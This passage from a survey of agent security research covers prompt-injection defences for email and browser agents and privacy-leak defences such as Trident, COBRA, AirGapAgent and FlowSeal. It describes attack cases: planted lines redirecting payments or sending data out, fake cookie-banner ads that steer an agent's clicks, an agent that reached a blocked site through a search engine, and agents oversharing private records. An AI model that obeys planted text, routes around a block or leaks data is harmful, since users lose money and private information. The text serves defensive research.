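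4. The planning model requests the payment. The monitor checks that the account came from the record and that the hidden amount is within the cap.
5. The agent sends the drafted reply to the caterer's contact and a confirmation to Jane.

Suppose an attacker has added two lines to the email. In one, they claim the caterer's bank details have changed and give a new account number. In the other, they ask the agent to send the attendee list, including colleagues' dietary and access needs, to an outside address.

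The planning model can handle the new account number only as a hidden variable with an untrusted label. If it tries to pay that account, the call fails because the account did not come from a vendor record. If it tries to email the attendee list to the outside address, that call fails because the address belongs neither to Jane nor to the caterer's contact on file. Both calls break the root policy, so the monitor refuses them without asking the user, but the agent can still pay the real caterer.

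The same rule would block the payment if the caterer really had changed banks and closed the old account. Someone would have to update the vendor record first, which a careful accounts department would require anyway.

### When the user has to decide

Some legitimate calls pass the root policy but not the rules for the current task. For example, if the caterer also charges a small fee for damage, the agent needs to make a second payment, which the task ceiling forbids. The monitor then shows the user the exact call, with the untrusted parts quoted and labelled. If the user approves, the agent may make that call once.

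An example from Dongol shows why the approval has to be so narrow. A user approves a reply, but the approval covers the agent's next email call, whatever its contents. A planted instruction can then cause the agent to send an email containing private data before the reply, using up the approval.

A user who expects several similar payments can ask for a new rule instead. The policy-writing model drafts it from the user's words, and the monitor installs it only if it fits within the root policy and the user confirms it.

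Trident's monitor approves a call without asking if all of the call's arguments are trusted, even if the call exceeds the task ceiling. An argument can count as trusted even if the planning model chose it because of an answer about the email. Approving these calls automatically reduces the number of questions, but it leaves the root policy as the only firm limit.

### The influence and feedback budgets

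A planted line can still make the reading model give a false answer, such as the name of the wrong vendor. Trident uses two budgets, measured in bits, to limit how much such answers can steer the agent over a whole task.

The influence budget, $\beta$, covers answers that the planning model may read. An answer with $n$ possible values uses $\log_2 n$ bits of the budget, whichever value comes back. Free text and email addresses don't come from small fixed sets, so they stay in hidden variables and use none of the budget.

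The feedback budget, $\sigma$, covers reports of success or failure. If the monitor refuses a payment because of a hidden value, the refusal reveals something about that value, and the planning model may try something else. Each report uses one bit of the budget if it could depend on hidden data. If the remaining budget is too small for a report, the monitor returns a fixed notice and doesn't carry out the request.

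Together, the budgets limit the number of observable courses of action among which an attacker can choose to

$$\lfloor 2^{\beta+\sigma} \rfloor.$$

An observable course of action consists of the planning model's requests, the monitor's replies, the calls that ran and how the run ended. It doesn't include the contents of hidden variables.

On the caterer's form, the answers about the invoice and the vendor together cost $1 + \log_2 3$, or about 2.58 bits. If the influence budget is exactly that large and there is no feedback charge, the limit is

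$$2^{1+\log_2 3} = 2 \times 3 = 6.$$

Each of the six pairs of answers leads to one course of action. An attacker can choose which of these the agent takes but can't add one in which it follows some other instruction.

In practice, reports of success and failure also count toward the limit. *Trident* works through the same task with $\beta = 3$ and $\sigma = 2$, which gives a limit of $2^5 = 32$ courses, though only ten are possible. One is that the form fails. If it succeeds and the email contains no invoice, the three vendor answers give three more. If there is an invoice, the monitor may accept or refuse the payment for each of the three vendors, which gives the other six.

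The limit grows quickly on longer tasks. In one recorded run, the user asked the agent to compare two offers for meeting equipment, choose the cheapest that could arrive on time and pay the supplier's usual account. An attacker had added a different account number to one offer. The agent paid the right account, at a cost of 10.8 bits of influence and 4 bits of feedback:

| What the planning model learned | Influence charge |
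|---|---|
| Whether each of the two offers could meet the deadline | 2 bits |
| Which of six past payments, if any, went to the chosen supplier | $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits |
| How many records were in the reply from the payment tool | 6 bits |

Budgets of that size would allow more than 28,000 courses of action, so the limit alone offers little reassurance. The policies matter more here, because those courses can contain only calls that the root policy permits.

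### What the theorems guarantee

*Trident* proves two theorems about the monitor. The first is that every call that runs satisfies the root policy. Each call also satisfies the task ceiling and the task policy, with two exceptions. An individually approved call can go beyond both, and a call under a new rule the user has confirmed can go beyond the ceiling. Text in an email can't create a new rule.

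The second theorem proves the limit of $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ courses of action. If both budgets are zero, an attacker can't change the course of action, as with a fixed plan that has no branches.

Neither theorem requires the models to behave well. The reading model could give whichever allowed answer the attacker wants, and the planning model could request the worst call available. The proofs do assume that:

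- every tool call goes through the monitor, and each model receives only its permitted inputs;
- tools correctly report which data an outsider could have influenced;
- the root policy stays fixed, and the solver that compares policies makes no mistakes;
- the approval screen shows the user the exact call;
- every permitted tool call succeeds, which a real mail server or bank can't promise.

The second theorem also compares only runs with the same trusted inputs, the same random choices by the models and the same decisions by the user.

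Correct labels may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. An administrator might label the vendor records trusted even though a web form lets vendors edit their own bank details. An attacker who gets into a vendor's account could then change those details, and the payment would pass every check.

Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, checked Trident's proofs. This is strong evidence that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but the software could still contain bugs like those in CaMeL's interpreter. The paper separately verifies selected routines in the monitor's Python code, including those for budgets and labels, and leaves verification of the full implementation to future work.

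Dongol's proofs, which a similar program called Isabelle/HOL has checked, cover agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. They compare such an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys planted text. The real agent is secure if planted text reveals nothing about the user's data that an attacker couldn't also learn from the imaginary agent. For example, if the user lets the agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, obeying a planted order to send the calendar reveals nothing extra, but obeying one to include a password-reset code reveals data the imaginary agent wouldn't.

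Dongol's framework excludes agents in which a model chooses every call, as the planning model does in Trident. Trident's theorems cover that case, but they concern actions and do not guarantee confidentiality.

### False claims, permitted harm and persuaded users

Trident does not check whether an email is true. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attack from misinformation by who has authority over the decision. In its example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The authorised amount in the record is $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. This is an attack because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false account of the damage would be misinformation, because the buyer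 is the right source for that answer.

A Trident template could stop the inflated refund by taking the amount from the order record, but the false account of the damage would pass any check on where data came from. The caterer's invoice has the same problem, since the caterer is the normal source for the amount owed. An inflated invoice under the $5,000 cap would go through unless someone compared it with the original quote.

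Such attacks are also hard for other policy systems to stop, because the attacks usually change a value inside a call that the task needs. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over five models, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs without a defence and 15.4% with Progent.

An attacker can also cause harm through choices that the policy permits. If a planted line makes the reading model name a different vendor, the agent may pay that vendor's genuine account. This is branch steering, as in a CaMeL plan with conditions, and a single answer from the reading model can be enough to cause it. The budgets don't limit the text in hidden variables, so the attacker could dictate the reply that the agent sends to the caterer. Trident also doesn't stop attacks without a tool call, such as a misleading summary for the user.

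When a harmful call passes the root policy but exceeds the task's own rules, the user may be the last safeguard. The lowest attack rates in Trident's tests assume the user rejects every approval request that shows the attacker's call. That is difficult when the agent's task comes from the email, because the attacker's request looks like one more item on the list. The approval screen would label the amount as untrusted whether a damage fee was false or genuine, since both would come from the email. To tell them apart, the user would probably have to ask Jane or phone the caterer.

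## What changes when the agent works in a web browser?

Most of the defences described so far check calls to named tools. A call to an email tool specifies the recipient and the message, so ordinary code can apply a rule to it. An agent that works in a web browser has tools such as "click" and "type" instead. The same click could open a message, delete it or pay a bill, depending on what is at that point on the screen.

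### Why a click is hard to check

Almost everything an agent does in a browser is an outgoing call, from loading a page to submitting a form. OpenAI's public-address check can cover page loads but not the text in a form, which is usually new and often private.

Rules on clicks and page visits are also easy to get around. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. The user asked Operator to investigate an issue (a public report about a software project) on GitHub. In the issue, the attacker had written instructions to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker's site. When Meng and colleagues tried to stop another agent from opening Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

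Planning ahead is also difficult. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) notes that a browser agent can see only the current page's buttons, and that later ones appear only after it acts. An ordinary browser agent therefore looks at a page, picks one action and looks again. This means the model reads any text an attacker has planted there while it is choosing its next click.

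A single page in an online shop can contain the shop's own buttons, customers' reviews and third-party advertisements. A defence has to read the page to work out what each button does, but an attacker may have written part of that page. Villa, Tan and colleagues call this the web entanglement problem in *Prismata* (2026).

### Writing the branches in advance

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole plan without looking at any data, so it seems a poor fit for browsing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it by having the planning model write many branches to cover possible screen states. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, operates desktop applications as well as browsers.

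A perception model takes the place of CaMeL's reading model. It can look at screenshots and the page's code but can't change the plan. Much of a plan repeats three steps:

1. The program asks the perception model to describe the screen.
2. The program asks a model whether the description matches an expected state, such as "a cookie banner is visible".
3. The program takes the branch for that answer. If it needs to click something, the perception model supplies the position.

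Such plans are much longer than those for AgentDojo's simulated accounts. The table gives averages per plan.

| Plans | Lines of code | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CaMeL on computer tasks, without NOVA's method | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| CaMeL-NOVA on computer tasks | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

Roughly half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

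Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, including the Chrome browser. They report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, meaning that it completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. It had five attempts at each task and completed only 31 (28%) on the first. The first attempt matters most for an agent that sends things out, since a failed attempt may already have sent an email or placed an order.

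Using the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B for perception, CaMeL-NOVA completed 15.0% of the 339 automatically scored tasks on the first attempt and 22.7% within three. UI-TARS alone completed 17.7%. CaMeL-NOVA completed 10 of the 46 Chrome tasks within three attempts. Task completion depended mainly on the planning model, so newer models should do better.

CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an agent without the defence. A version built on FIDES reached similar utility but used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model at every step.

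### Branch steering

Like other plans with conditions, a CaMeL-NOVA plan is vulnerable to branch steering, in which an attacker fakes what the agent sees so that the agent takes a dangerous branch of its own plan.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with cookie banners. Many browsing plans begin by closing one, so an attacker can predict this step without knowing the rest of the task. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. When the program queries the perception model for the banner's position, the model returns the position of the advertisement. The program clicks there, which takes the agent to the attacker's site even though it has followed its plan.

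Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of checking the perception model's output. The first compared the screenshot with the page's code. This caught the attack in simple Google banners, which the code marked as advertisements, but failed with HTML5 banners, where the attacker could make the code look like a cookie notice too. The second used additional models to check the output, but these could not reliably detect fake banners without also rejecting genuine ones. The attacker could also alter an advertisement's pixels so that the perception model chose it and the checking models accepted the choice.

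CaMeL can apply policies to the values in a call, but CaMeL-NOVA has no such policies, because a rule about a recipient means little when the call is a click at certain coordinates. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, using STEER-Bench, a benchmark they built for these attacks. In 74 shared test cases, attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA and 90.5% against an ordinary agent. The researchers chose cases that target this weakness, so the rates don't predict how often a typical attack would work. The results do show that a fixed plan offers almost no protection against an attacker who needs only to change a value or a branch.

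### Rules on requests instead of clicks

The request a browser sends to a site usually has a fixed meaning, unlike the click that triggers it. On GitLab, a software-hosting site similar to GitHub, one particular request adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button triggered it. Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a browser extension that acts as a reference monitor for these requests.

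It relies on an agent sitemap, which lists a site's requests and names the operation each one performs. For example, part of Amazon's map covers viewing the cart, changing it and placing an order. A rule can allow an operation, forbid it or set a condition, such as a maximum order of $50. It can also cap the number of orders.

A language model chooses from a list of ready-made rules using only the user's request and the rules' descriptions, and the user confirms the choice. The chosen rules then stay fixed, so nothing on a web page can make them more permissive.

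To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full control of the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, including deleting a project and stealing access tokens. The user's task required only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. With ceLLMate, pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, a small delay compared with the time a model takes to choose each action.

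ceLLMate does not follow the agent's progress through the task. If the user allows a purchase only under certain circumstances, permission to buy remains available even when the agent should be doing something else.

### Permissions for each branch

COBRA, the system that Zingrillo and colleagues developed, combines a branching plan with checks on requests. Before the agent reads any web page, the planning model writes the plan and then lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. Each branch's permissions take effect when the agent enters the branch and expire when it leaves.

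Suppose a user lets an agent pay invoices of up to $500 on a purchasing site, but wants it to post a comment asking for approval of larger ones. An attacker makes a $4,000 invoice look like one for $400. The agent takes the payment branch, but the payment request contains the real amount, so COBRA blocks it. If the attacker instead makes a $400 invoice look like one for $4,000, the agent posts an unnecessary comment. COBRA allows this because it checks the request, not whether the agent chose the right branch.

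The check works only if the important value appears in the request. Some shops' checkout requests contain item numbers but no total, so COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could display a false one.

If a task needs a sensitive value, such as a delivery address, that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA is supposed to ask before it starts. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases.

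None of STEER-Bench's 199 attack cases succeeded against the complete COBRA system. When Zingrillo and colleagues turned off the protection that each case was meant to test, 174 succeeded. COBRA retained 97% of utility when there was no attack, and its rules wrongly blocked work in four of 138 runs.

Planning without seeing the screen reduces utility more on harder tasks. COBRA, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both planning and perception, completed 38.8% of 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that adds named tools. An ordinary agent with the same model completed 51.0%. Both had up to five attempts at each task.

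### What WASP shows about site maps

WASP, the browser benchmark on which Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia, has 21 attacker goals on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Zingrillo and colleagues used it to compare two levels of detail in COBRA's rules. Host-level rules specify only which sites the agent may contact. Operation-level rules use a site map to specify what it may do on each site.

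| Type of attack | Number | Host-level rules | Operation-level rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a request to another site | 5 | All blocked | All blocked |
| Uses a forbidden operation on a permitted site | 14 | All succeeded | All blocked |
| Puts harmful text in a permitted post | 2 | Outside enforcement | Outside enforcement |

Host-level rules, which specify only the site, failed to stop 14 of the 19 request-level attacks, while operation-level rules stopped all 19. In one attack, the user wanted a comment on a GitLab issue, and the planted instruction told the agent to add a deploy key, which gives another computer access to a project's code. Both requests go to GitLab, so a host-level rule can't allow the comment and block the key.

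In the remaining two of the 21 attacks, the agent sends the kind of request the user authorised, and the harm comes from its wording. COBRA can restrict a field to a known address or amount, but it has no fixed rule for judging a free-text comment. For an agent that writes on public websites, this gap is more serious than the small number of cases might suggest, because a comment can also contain private data.

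WASP is better for showing which requests a rule can tell apart than for estimating how often attacks succeed. Meng and colleagues note that it has only two user tasks per site and uses fixed attacks, which newer models often resist.

### Hiding strangers' text

A browser agent can also choose its actions one at a time in relative safety if it never reads text written by strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces reviews, comments and similar parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent can still see the site's own menus and buttons, so it doesn't need to plan in advance for every possible screen.

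If the agent needs information from a hidden region, it queries a reading model, which returns an answer of a fixed type, as in FIDES. Some tasks need free text, such as a contributor's email address, which the reading model can return only after the user has approved it.

Masking preserved the agent's utility on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites and cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much as browsing without it. Nikolić and colleagues also strengthened WASP's GitLab attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the new attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the model's instructions and never with masking. The rate rose to 6% when the researchers deliberately left the attacker's issue text visible, so one wrong label can remove the guarantee.

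Even when the labels are correct, the reading model can give a false answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to give "stefan01" access to a software project. The usernames in the search results are hidden from the agent, so it asks the reading model whether each one is "stefan01". An attacker who has registered a username that starts with "stefan" and contains a planted instruction might get the model to answer yes, and the agent would then give the attacker access to the project.

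Site owners are the natural people to label their pages. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three real sites by hand and needed 15 to 30 rules for each. A language model can also infer the labels from the page's code after a program has removed the text. The model missed none of the untrusted element groups on Reddit, about 6% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

Villa and colleagues' system, Prismata, also works without the owner's help. It hides content the task doesn't need and disables buttons outside the task. To judge a button, it gives a language model only the button and the parts of the page that enclose it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision. In a sample of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real websites, only 1.2% enclosed anything the agent could click or fill in.

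Prismata reduced the average success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, it lowered the agent's utility only slightly, from 29.9% to 26.6%, but the agent was weak even without Prismata, so we can learn little from this test about longer or harder work. Prismata handles only text, so it would not protect an agent that reads instructions in images.

### Who would maintain the site maps?

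A detailed description of a site can improve utility as well as security. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, which gives the planning model a documented list of a site's operations. The model writes and tests a complete program before any live page loads. If the program fails, the model can revise it using error messages that contain no website content.

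On 581 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, Baya averaged 77.8% utility across three models. An ordinary browser agent averaged 55.1%, or 66.7% when it could also use Baya's list of operations. On GitLab, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 92.9% of tasks and masking completed 75.3%. Baya took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task on average, compared with 60 seconds and $0.16 for the ordinary browser agent.

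These costs don't include the work of describing each site. Chow and colleagues wrote the descriptions by hand because the sites' official APIs were incomplete and poorly documented. The API for WebArena's discussion forum, for instance, had no operation for voting or replying. Someone also has to update a description whenever its site changes.

Meng and colleagues expect site developers to publish and maintain the maps, since they know what each request does and already write other security rules for browsers. Zingrillo and colleagues are less confident, because some site owners earn advertising revenue from human visitors and others may not want to expose their operations to agents. A company's administrator or a trusted outside group could maintain the maps instead.

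Zingrillo and colleagues built MESA, software that explores a site and drafts a map of it. Without corrections, its maps contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 Chrome tasks on outside websites and 18 of 26 Reddit tasks. A person still has to review each draft, partly because, as Chow and colleagues warn, planted text could influence a model that explores the site.

COBRA uses a map only after the user approves it, and any changed version needs approval too. If the user continues without approving the changes, COBRA applies host-level rules. Few people could judge a list of web requests, so this arrangement makes more sense for a company whose administrator manages a few work sites. An agent that compares prices across dozens of unfamiliar shops would probably have only host-level rules, which would still let an attacker misuse the user's account at any shop the rules allow.

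## What can still leak to a permitted recipient?

Rules on what a browser agent may do on a site can stop it from adding a login key, but they can't detect private data in a permitted comment. Likewise, an email to the right person can include something that person should not have. An agent can also reveal a secret through its behaviour, such as accepting one meeting and declining another, even if no message contains the secret.

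### The same fact for a doctor and an employer

If a user takes medication for depression, an agent booking them a doctor's appointment may need to mention it, but an agent arranging a job interview should leave it out. The fact is equally sensitive in both cases, so the agent can't use a label such as "secret" to decide whether to share it.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, explains the difference. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so a disclosure is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow, all of which have to fit:

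- the person the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the terms on which it passes, such as a patient telling a doctor something in confidence.

The reader lists in FIDES specify who may receive information, but not for what purpose. That matters when one person has two roles, a case that *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) treats separately. If the user's doctor also runs the local football club, a reader list that lets the doctor see the user's medication would also let the agent mention it in an email about Saturday's match. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a milder example: a postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a question to product support. Under its test, a disclosure must be both appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the user's task.

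Current agents often send permitted recipients information they don't need, even with no attacker involved. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 simulated office tasks. In one, a recruiter asked an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to send the hiring manager an update on a candidate. The manager was the right recipient, but the agent included a sensitive background-check record that the update did not need.

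The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent toolkit. The agents protected obvious identifiers best. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%.

These rates are too high to use as a forecast for ordinary work, because a language model had reworded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a "self-contained" briefing. The tasks never asked for the protected data. Language models also decided which disclosures counted as inappropriate, though Guo and colleagues kept only items that got the same judgment under three simulated attitudes to privacy. The results are better used as evidence that inappropriate disclosure remains a large problem even when the recipient list is correct.

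### AirGapAgent

One remedy is to withhold data the task doesn't need. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for agents that talk on a user's behalf to outsiders such as a restaurant's booking service.

Bagdasarian and colleagues describe context hijacking, in which an outsider tries to change the agent's understanding of the situation. In one example, the agent is booking a table when the restaurant claims that aliens have invaded and will attack Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. The model treats the story as true and sharing the age as appropriate. This attack is hard to prevent through training because the agent must share the same data in some other situation, which the attacker only has to imitate.

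AirGapAgent splits the work between two models:

1. The user describes the task.
2. Before any contact with the outsider, the first model, called the minimiser, reads the task and the user's data and selects what the task needs.
3. The second model talks to the outsider and has access only to that selection.
4. If the outsider asks for something else, the agent can ask the user to approve it. A doctor, for example, may have a good reason to ask about exercise.

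If $t$ is the task and $U$ is all the user's data, the minimiser $M$ produces

$$U_{\min} = M(t, U).$$

The formula does not include the outsider's question, so the question can't influence the selection. The outsider may still fool the second model, but can obtain at most $U_{\min}$.

In the tests, an ordinary agent built on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the data it should have when outsiders asked directly. A single hijacking question reduced this to 45%. AirGapAgent withheld 97% under the same attack. The tests used 20 invented people, each described by 26 fields such as age, medication and favourite food. For 14 of these fields, the right decision differed between a doctor's appointment and a job interview, so a fixed list of private fields would not have worked.

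An inbox is much harder to minimise than 26 labelled fields. One email may contain a delivery date, a budget and a remark about a colleague's health, and the agent may be unable to identify which it needs until it has read the customer's question. The design also assumes that the user's data is trustworthy, but some emails in an inbox come from strangers, and a planted one could influence the minimiser.

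The minimiser can make mistakes even with trustworthy data, and Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that a language model offers no formal guarantee. If it wrongly includes the medication in the data for a job interview, the employer can get it by asking. The separation is still useful because an attacker can't cause such a mistake during the conversation.

### Leaks through ordinary conversation

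A newer system, FlowSeal, leaves the data available to the agent and checks each message before it goes out. Shim, Karim and colleagues designed it after finding three ways to obtain private data without prompt injection (*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, 2026). In their main example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife, Emily, wants to find out what it is.

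Emily can create a shared page for "professional notes", fill in one section and ask Jane to complete the other. The agent treats this as joint work and writes the diagnosis into the page.

Emily can also list true and false claims about Mark and ask Jane to delete the ones that don't match Jane's records. The agent never has to write anything private, but the entries it leaves are the true ones. She needs some good guesses for this to work.

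The third method uses two channels. Emily emails Jane to ask for a reply containing only the word "completed", while a shared page contains a request for the full details of the case. The email reply is harmless, and the agent does not connect that reply with what it writes on the page.

These attacks worked well against a prompt that an automated search had produced in earlier research. The prompt told the model that when someone requests information, it must check who is asking, request the owner's consent and wait. This had held leakage to between 1.9% and 3.0% of protected items against the older attacks. But the model follows this procedure only if it recognises a request for information, and an invitation to edit a page doesn't look like one.

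### How FlowSeal checks a message

Before the agent starts, someone registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Software can do part of this using email headers and document permissions. When the agent tries to send or write something, ordinary code stops the call and makes up to three checks:

1. The destination check looks up the recipient. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks messages to any that the owner has blacklisted. Messages to everyone else need further checks.
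2. The taint tracker identifies the protected records that could have influenced the message and that this recipient may not receive. A summary of two records keeps the restrictions of both. If no restricted record is involved, the message goes out.
3. Otherwise, a separate language model, the content checker, compares those records with the proposed message. It returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.

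The content checker does not receive the conversation, so Emily's story about joint work can't influence it directly. In the clean-up attack, the checker can compare the entries that would remain on the page with Mark's real records. If the checker blocks a message, the agent can rewrite the message or ask Mark for permission to share the record.

The table shows the percentage of protected items that leaked in 105 scenarios, each run three times. The last row shows utility on harmless requests, such as asking for general advice on supporting Mark.

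| Test | Simpler consent prompt | Strict consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared page to complete | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Database to clean up | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Utility on harmless requests | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items across the eight attacks that Shim and colleagues tried. Its utility was close to that of the best alternative, the simpler consent prompt, which scored 75.9%. It cost about 1.7 US cents more per run than an agent with no defence and took 37% longer, partly because the agent had to rewrite blocked messages.

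In a smaller test of the clean-up attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7% of items leaked with PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a language model judges whether each flow is appropriate. None leaked with FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker's model had read the attacker's page, which described the disclosure as medical "treatment coordination", and accepted that description. An attacker can therefore mislead a model that applies contextual integrity by giving it a false reason for the flow. The test counted only facts copied word for word, so it could have missed reworded leaks.

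The 72.4% utility figure comes from requests that required no private information, so it is weak evidence about an agent whose job is to share such information. In a separate test, the recipient had a legitimate reason to ask and the owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. That result is more relevant than the 72.4% to an operator whose agent sends medical records to specialists.

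### What is guaranteed when a model judges the content?

Shim and colleagues prove that information from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the content checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof guarantees that the check takes place, but not that its answer is right.

Their tests with parts of FlowSeal switched off show how much depends on this answer. These figures are for the shared-page attack:

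| Version | Items leaked | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Content checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Content checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No code to stop and check calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

Without a working content checker, an operator must choose between an agent that leaks a quarter of the items and one that does no useful work. The 0.0% is partly a result of the test, in which every recipient was unknown and owners ignored requests for consent. The difference between 0.5% and 1.3% probably means little, because a checker that approves nothing should not leak more than one that approves some messages.

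The content checker's task is easier than judging contextual integrity. It only has to decide whether a message reveals anything from certain records, while the registered permissions and the owner determine who may receive them. This narrow task is probably why it makes few mistakes, but it still misses some reworded facts and sometimes blocks a message that mentions a record without revealing its contents. Shim and colleagues also warn that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

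FlowSeal protects only registered records. In one failed test, the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered. FlowSeal also skips the content check for trusted recipients, so it would not stop the agent from telling the doctor who runs the football club about the medication. If an agent mostly writes to people the user trusts, the operator would need to apply the content check to them too, with a separate list of permitted records for each purpose.

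Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, which they leave to other defences. The content checker never receives the conversation, but the draft message it checks may quote the attacker's words, including an instruction to answer SAFE. An agent that reads mail from strangers therefore also needs protection against planted instructions.

### When the reply contains no secret

A perfect content checker could still miss a leak if the secret affects the agent's actions instead of its words. Suppose an agent answers meeting requests by accepting if the user is free and declining if not. The word "Accepted" contains nothing copied from the calendar, but the person who sent the request learns that the user is free at that time.

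Security researchers use two standards that give different results for this agent. Explicit secrecy forbids private data from flowing directly into something an outsider can observe. Non-interference is stricter and requires that private data have no effect on what the outsider observes.

To test non-interference, imagine running the agent twice with the same public input $p$, here the meeting request, and two different secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$, here two calendars. If $\mathrm{Obs}$ is everything the outsider observes, then for every such pair

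$$\mathrm{Obs}(s_1, p) = \mathrm{Obs}(s_2, p).$$

The meeting agent fails this test because a free calendar produces "Accepted" and a busy one produces "Sorry".

Explicit secrecy asks what would happen if the agent took the same steps with a different secret. Let $g$ be the steps from one run, and let $\mathrm{Out}$ be the part of their effect that outsiders can observe. The requirement is

$$\mathrm{Out}(g(s_1)) = \mathrm{Out}(g(s_2)).$$

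When the user is free, the agent checks the calendar and sends "Accepted". Repeating those steps with a busy calendar still sends "Accepted", so the agent passes. The test doesn't account for the different steps the agent would have taken if it had seen a busy calendar. An agent that pasted the calendar into its reply would fail both tests.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues chose this over non-interference because, once an agent has made a call that may have read private data, non-interference would essentially ban every later call that outsiders can observe. What the model has read might influence which call it makes next, and nobody can rule this out by looking at the call. Under non-interference, once the Project X agent had searched the mailbox, it could not email anyone outside the mailbox's permitted readers, even to say "I'll be late". The meeting agent would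 have to give every sender the same answer, which would make it useless.

Explicit secrecy is therefore the more practical standard for outgoing work, but the leaks it permits can add up. A stranger who requests each of the 16 half-hour slots between nine and five learns when the user is free that day. An operator can reduce this leakage by limiting how many requests the agent answers from each sender. Trident's budgets would not reduce it, because they limit how much an email can steer the agent rather than how much the agent's replies reveal.

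### Machine-checked verdicts on plans with two models

Under Dongol's relative security, an agent may disclose whatever the user's plan already discloses, even a calendar pasted into a reply, but not what a planted instruction adds. An agent can pass either this standard or explicit secrecy and fail the other. Dongol's November 2026 paper applies relative security to 25 small example agents. Three of them separate planning from reading, as CaMeL does, and the attacker controls the reading model's answers.

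| Agent | What can happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Values have no tags | The reading model copies private notes into its answer, and the plan sends the answer to the attacker | Leaks |
| Values have tags | The monitor refuses any outgoing message that contains a private value | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
| Values have tags, and the plan has a branch | The plan sends "1" or "0", depending on the reading model's answer | Leaks one bit |

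The first verdict confirms that separating planning from reading does not protect the contents of a message. Adding tags fixes this, but in Dongol's example the monitor also refuses the honest reply. The agent is secure there because it sends the other person nothing, which means it can't do its job.

The agent with a branch leaks because "1" and "0" are fixed values in the plan, so they carry no private tag and both messages pass the check. The reading model can base its answer on something in the notes, such as whether the user has accepted a job offer, and the choice of message then reveals it. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy, as the meeting agent does. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also tagging values according to the conditions that control them, but Dongol's proofs do not cover that mode.

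An agent can be relatively secure and still reveal a lot in one request, because the definition only covers whether an attacker could have told two secrets apart using some honest request. Suppose a planted instruction makes the meeting agent send its whole calendar. Any two different calendars differ in at least one slot, and an honest request for that slot would have told them apart. The agent therefore still meets the definition, although the attacker has learned from one email what would otherwise have taken many. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this case. An operator who reads that an agent is "relatively secure" should check which version the proof uses.

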